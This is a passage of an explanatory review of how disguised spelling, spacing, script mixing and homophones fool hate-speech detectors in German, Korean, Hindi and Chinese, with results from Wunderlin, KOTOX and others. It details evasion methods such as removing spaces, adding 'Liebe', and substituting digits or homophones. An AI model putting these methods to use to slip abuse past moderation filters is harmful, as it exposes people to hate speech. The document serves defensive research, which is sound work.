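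Adversarial training could spread labelling errors, because perturbed examples keep their original labels. Five perturbed copies of a mislabelled AAE tweet would add five more wrong labels. If developers perturb only abusive messages, the detector may learn to treat odd spelling as abuse, which would also penalise people who write as they speak. Correcting the labels first and then perturbing harmless AAE messages as well would address both problems.

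Some research on dialect bias uses "adversarial training" in a different sense. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a detector to rely less on features of AAE, rather than to withstand disguised text. They reported substantially fewer false alarms on AAE, but Zhou and colleagues described the improvement in fairness as small.

### The 2018 tests repeated in German

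In 2022, Wunderlin repeated the six attacks of Gröndahl and colleagues on two German detectors. Perspective still used an older model for German, and HateMonitors had placed first at detecting hateful or offensive German posts in a 2019 competition. She disguised 2,550 posts, 850 from each of three datasets, of which 213 were hateful. HateMonitors labelled almost nothing as hate speech, so she also counted posts it labelled offensive. The table gives F1 for the hate class.

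| Change to the text | Perspective | HateMonitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.249 |
| Typos | 0.241 | 0.167 |
| Spaces inserted at random | 0.214 | 0.093 |
| All spaces removed | 0.165 | 0.017 |
| All spaces removed, "Liebe" ("love") added | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Digits for letters | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Spaces between all letters | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The zeros overstate the danger from ordinary users, because the program altered words throughout each post. In one hateful comment, putting digits into three key words lowered Perspective's score from 0.95 to 0.61, and putting them into every word lowered it to 0.33. Wunderlin also translated the nine English sentences from the 2018 test of Perspective into German. Removing the spaces and adding "love" lowered their toxicity scores by an average of 0.28 in English and 0.37 in German, so Perspective was only somewhat weaker in German.

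Because Wunderlin added typos to the harmless posts too, her results show how misspellings affect false alarms. HateMonitors flagged 454 posts before she added typos and 649 after. Together with the F1 scores, these totals imply that the number of hateful posts it caught fell from 83 to 72, while false alarms rose from 371 to 577, or from 16% to about 25% of the harmless posts. A reliable spelling corrector might therefore reduce false alarms for people who type badly, although Wunderlin tested no defences.

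With all spaces removed, Perspective gave more than 1,500 different posts the same score of 0.702, just above Wunderlin's threshold of 0.65. Adding "Liebe" lowered that score to 0.071. Without "Liebe", Perspective's F1 was 0.165, barely higher than the 0.154 that a detector would get by flagging every post.

A corrector could also damage text written in German dialects. One of the datasets contains a Swiss German post that some annotators couldn't understand, and a corrector trained on standard German would probably treat much of it as misspelt.

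### Why rules written for English fail in other scripts

Rules written for English cause more trouble in languages that use other scripts. Replacing every Cyrillic "о" with a Latin "o" would corrupt ordinary Russian. A developer could apply the rule only to words that mix alphabets, but some people mix scripts for legitimate reasons. Lee and colleagues note that Koreans are used to reading Hangul (the Korean alphabet), basic Chinese characters and Latin letters, and are familiar with mixed writing from signs, names and the media.

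Spacing rules have a similar problem. Meta's normaliser joins runs of single characters because "i d i o t" is unlikely to be ordinary English. In Korean, "이 책 좀 줘" ("Give me this book") consists of four one-character words, and the rule would merge them all.

An ordinary spelling corrector can also mistake a small change in Hangul for a large one. Each written character is a block containing an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. For example, 바보 (*babo*, "fool") can become 밥오, which sounds the same. The second ㅂ has moved to the end of the first block, and a silent ㅇ has taken its place. A corrector that compares whole characters finds that both have changed. If it first splits the blocks into letters, the only difference is the added ㅇ.

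People may also type a language in a script other than its usual one. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on harmless sentences that resembled hate speech and on hateful sentences without slurs or swear words. Their Hindi test sentences were in Latin letters, but their word list was in the native script, so it matched nothing. As a result, it raised no false alarms and missed all the hate speech.

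Larger models did not solve this problem. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. In nine languages, the two larger models averaged 81%, compared with 65% for a smaller one. In Hindi written in Latin letters, all three scored 54%, and in Arabic the two larger models reached only 59%. All three were designed to check requests to chatbots, so systems built to moderate posts may do better.

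### KOTOX and disguised Korean

Lee and colleagues built their Korean dataset, KOTOX, around disguises that depend on the language and its script. Experts in Korean studied reviews from travel and map websites and derived 17 disguise rules in five classes. The last column shows how often HateBERT, an English detector that Lee and colleagues retrained on KOTOX, misclassified sentences disguised using each class of rules.

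| Class | What changes | Rules | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonological | The spelling, while the sound stays similar | 8 | 바보 ("fool") → 밥오 | 27% |
| Iconological | Characters, replaced by look-alikes or rotated forms | 3 | 멍멍이 ("doggy") → 댕댕이 | 29% |
| Transliteration | The script or language | 3 | 수상해 ("suspicious") → 水상해 | 29% |
| Syntactic | The spacing or the order of syllables | 2 | 외국여행 ("trip abroad") → 외여국행 | 35% |
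| Pragmatic | Added symbols and emojis | 1 | Hearts and brackets around "fool" | 36% |

Each sentence contains two to four disguises, so the error rates don't isolate the effect of any one class.

The source material was K/DA, a dataset in which a language model rewrote harmless Korean sentences as toxic ones. Three annotators independently reviewed its 7,555 pairs for problems such as wrong labels, unintelligible text and personal information. All three accepted 5,160. Removing very short sentences and keeping only one toxic version of each harmless sentence left 2,294 pairs.

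A program then made three disguised versions of every pair, one with two rules, one with three and one with four. Each rule targeted 30% or 50% of the words. The program checked the result after each rule and tried another rule if the check failed. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, handled the two kinds of transliteration that depend on context. This produced 6,882 disguised pairs, split into 5,505 for training, 687 for validation and 690 for testing. The size of each set is a multiple of three, which suggests that the three versions of each pair were kept in the same set and that the detectors weren't tested on sentences they had seen in another disguise.

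The next table gives F1 on clean and disguised sentences. Lee and colleagues label the RoBERTa detector as English, but their appendix describes a multilingual model.

| Training | HateBERT, clean | HateBERT, disguised | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, disguised | XLM-R, clean | XLM-R, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on this dataset | 36.6 | 36.3 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| Clean sentences | 76.7 | 65.9 | 91.9 | 70.0 | 95.1 | 53.7 |
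| Disguised sentences | 77.2 | 71.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 78.4 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Much of the improvement for HateBERT and RoBERTa came simply from training on Korean. Training on disguised sentences instead of clean ones, a clearer test of the disguises' effect, raised F1 on disguised text by 6 points for HateBERT, 15 for RoBERTa and 36 for XLM-R.

The 36-point gain is the least certain. Lee and colleagues report that XLM-R, when trained on clean sentences, had a mean F1 of 95.06 on clean text over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.56. Three scores that can't exceed 100 can't have that mean and standard deviation, so at least one of the figures is wrong. One of the runs may have failed.

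None of the detectors lost F1 on clean text when trained on disguised sentences, unlike the English detectors of Kurita and colleagues. The paired design may have helped by keeping the detectors from treating a disguise as evidence of toxicity. However, F1 on a test set that is half toxic doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise on a forum.

HateBERT also got better at handling sentences with more disguises than it had trained on, though it had seen all the disguise rules in training. On sentences with four disguises, it scored 63.0 after training on clean text, 66.3 after training on sentences with two disguises, and 72.0 after training on all three levels.

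Restoring the text before classification carries a different risk, which is that the model may change the meaning. In their error analysis, Lee and colleagues found that disguised characters remained in only 1% of the outputs. The restoration models usually wrote fluent Korean but sometimes invented content. For example, one changed "seafood" to "beef" and "Netflix" to "inside". A moderator who read only the restored sentence would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

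Text disguised with symbols and emojis was the hardest for HateBERT to classify, but the restoration model removed them almost perfectly. Stripping symbols with a simple rule before classification might therefore help more than further training, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### Sound and shape in Chinese

Chinese normalisers need to compare both sound and shape. Many characters share a pronunciation, and most consist of smaller parts that also occur in other characters. A defence can give each character one code for its sound and another for its parts, then compare the codes with those of known insults. Ma and colleagues' defence against similar-sounding insults used sound codes, and a language model to reject replacements that didn't fit the sentence.

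That check is important because ordinary characters often match in both sound and shape. 妈 ("mother") and 吗 (which marks a question) both contain 马 ("horse"), and all three sound like *ma*. This happens because one part of a Chinese character often indicates its pronunciation. If a defence treated sound and shape as independent signs of disguise, it would overestimate the chance of disguise and rewrite harmless words.

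Chinese text also has no spaces between words, so a simple filter has to look for listed terms anywhere in a sentence, even across word boundaries. Sabadin and colleagues searched Chinese this way with a word list, which flagged 41.5% of the harmless look-alike sentences and still missed 54.3% of the hateful sentences without slurs.

Detectors without such defences are vulnerable. Lee and colleagues cite *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), in which replacing Chinese words with homophones and emojis caused large drops in performance. Training on disguised examples can help, but in Yang and colleagues' test, training on only ten examples led to many false alarms. A defence that uses sound and shape could also raise false alarms, so developers need to test it on harmless messages, including names and everyday homophones.
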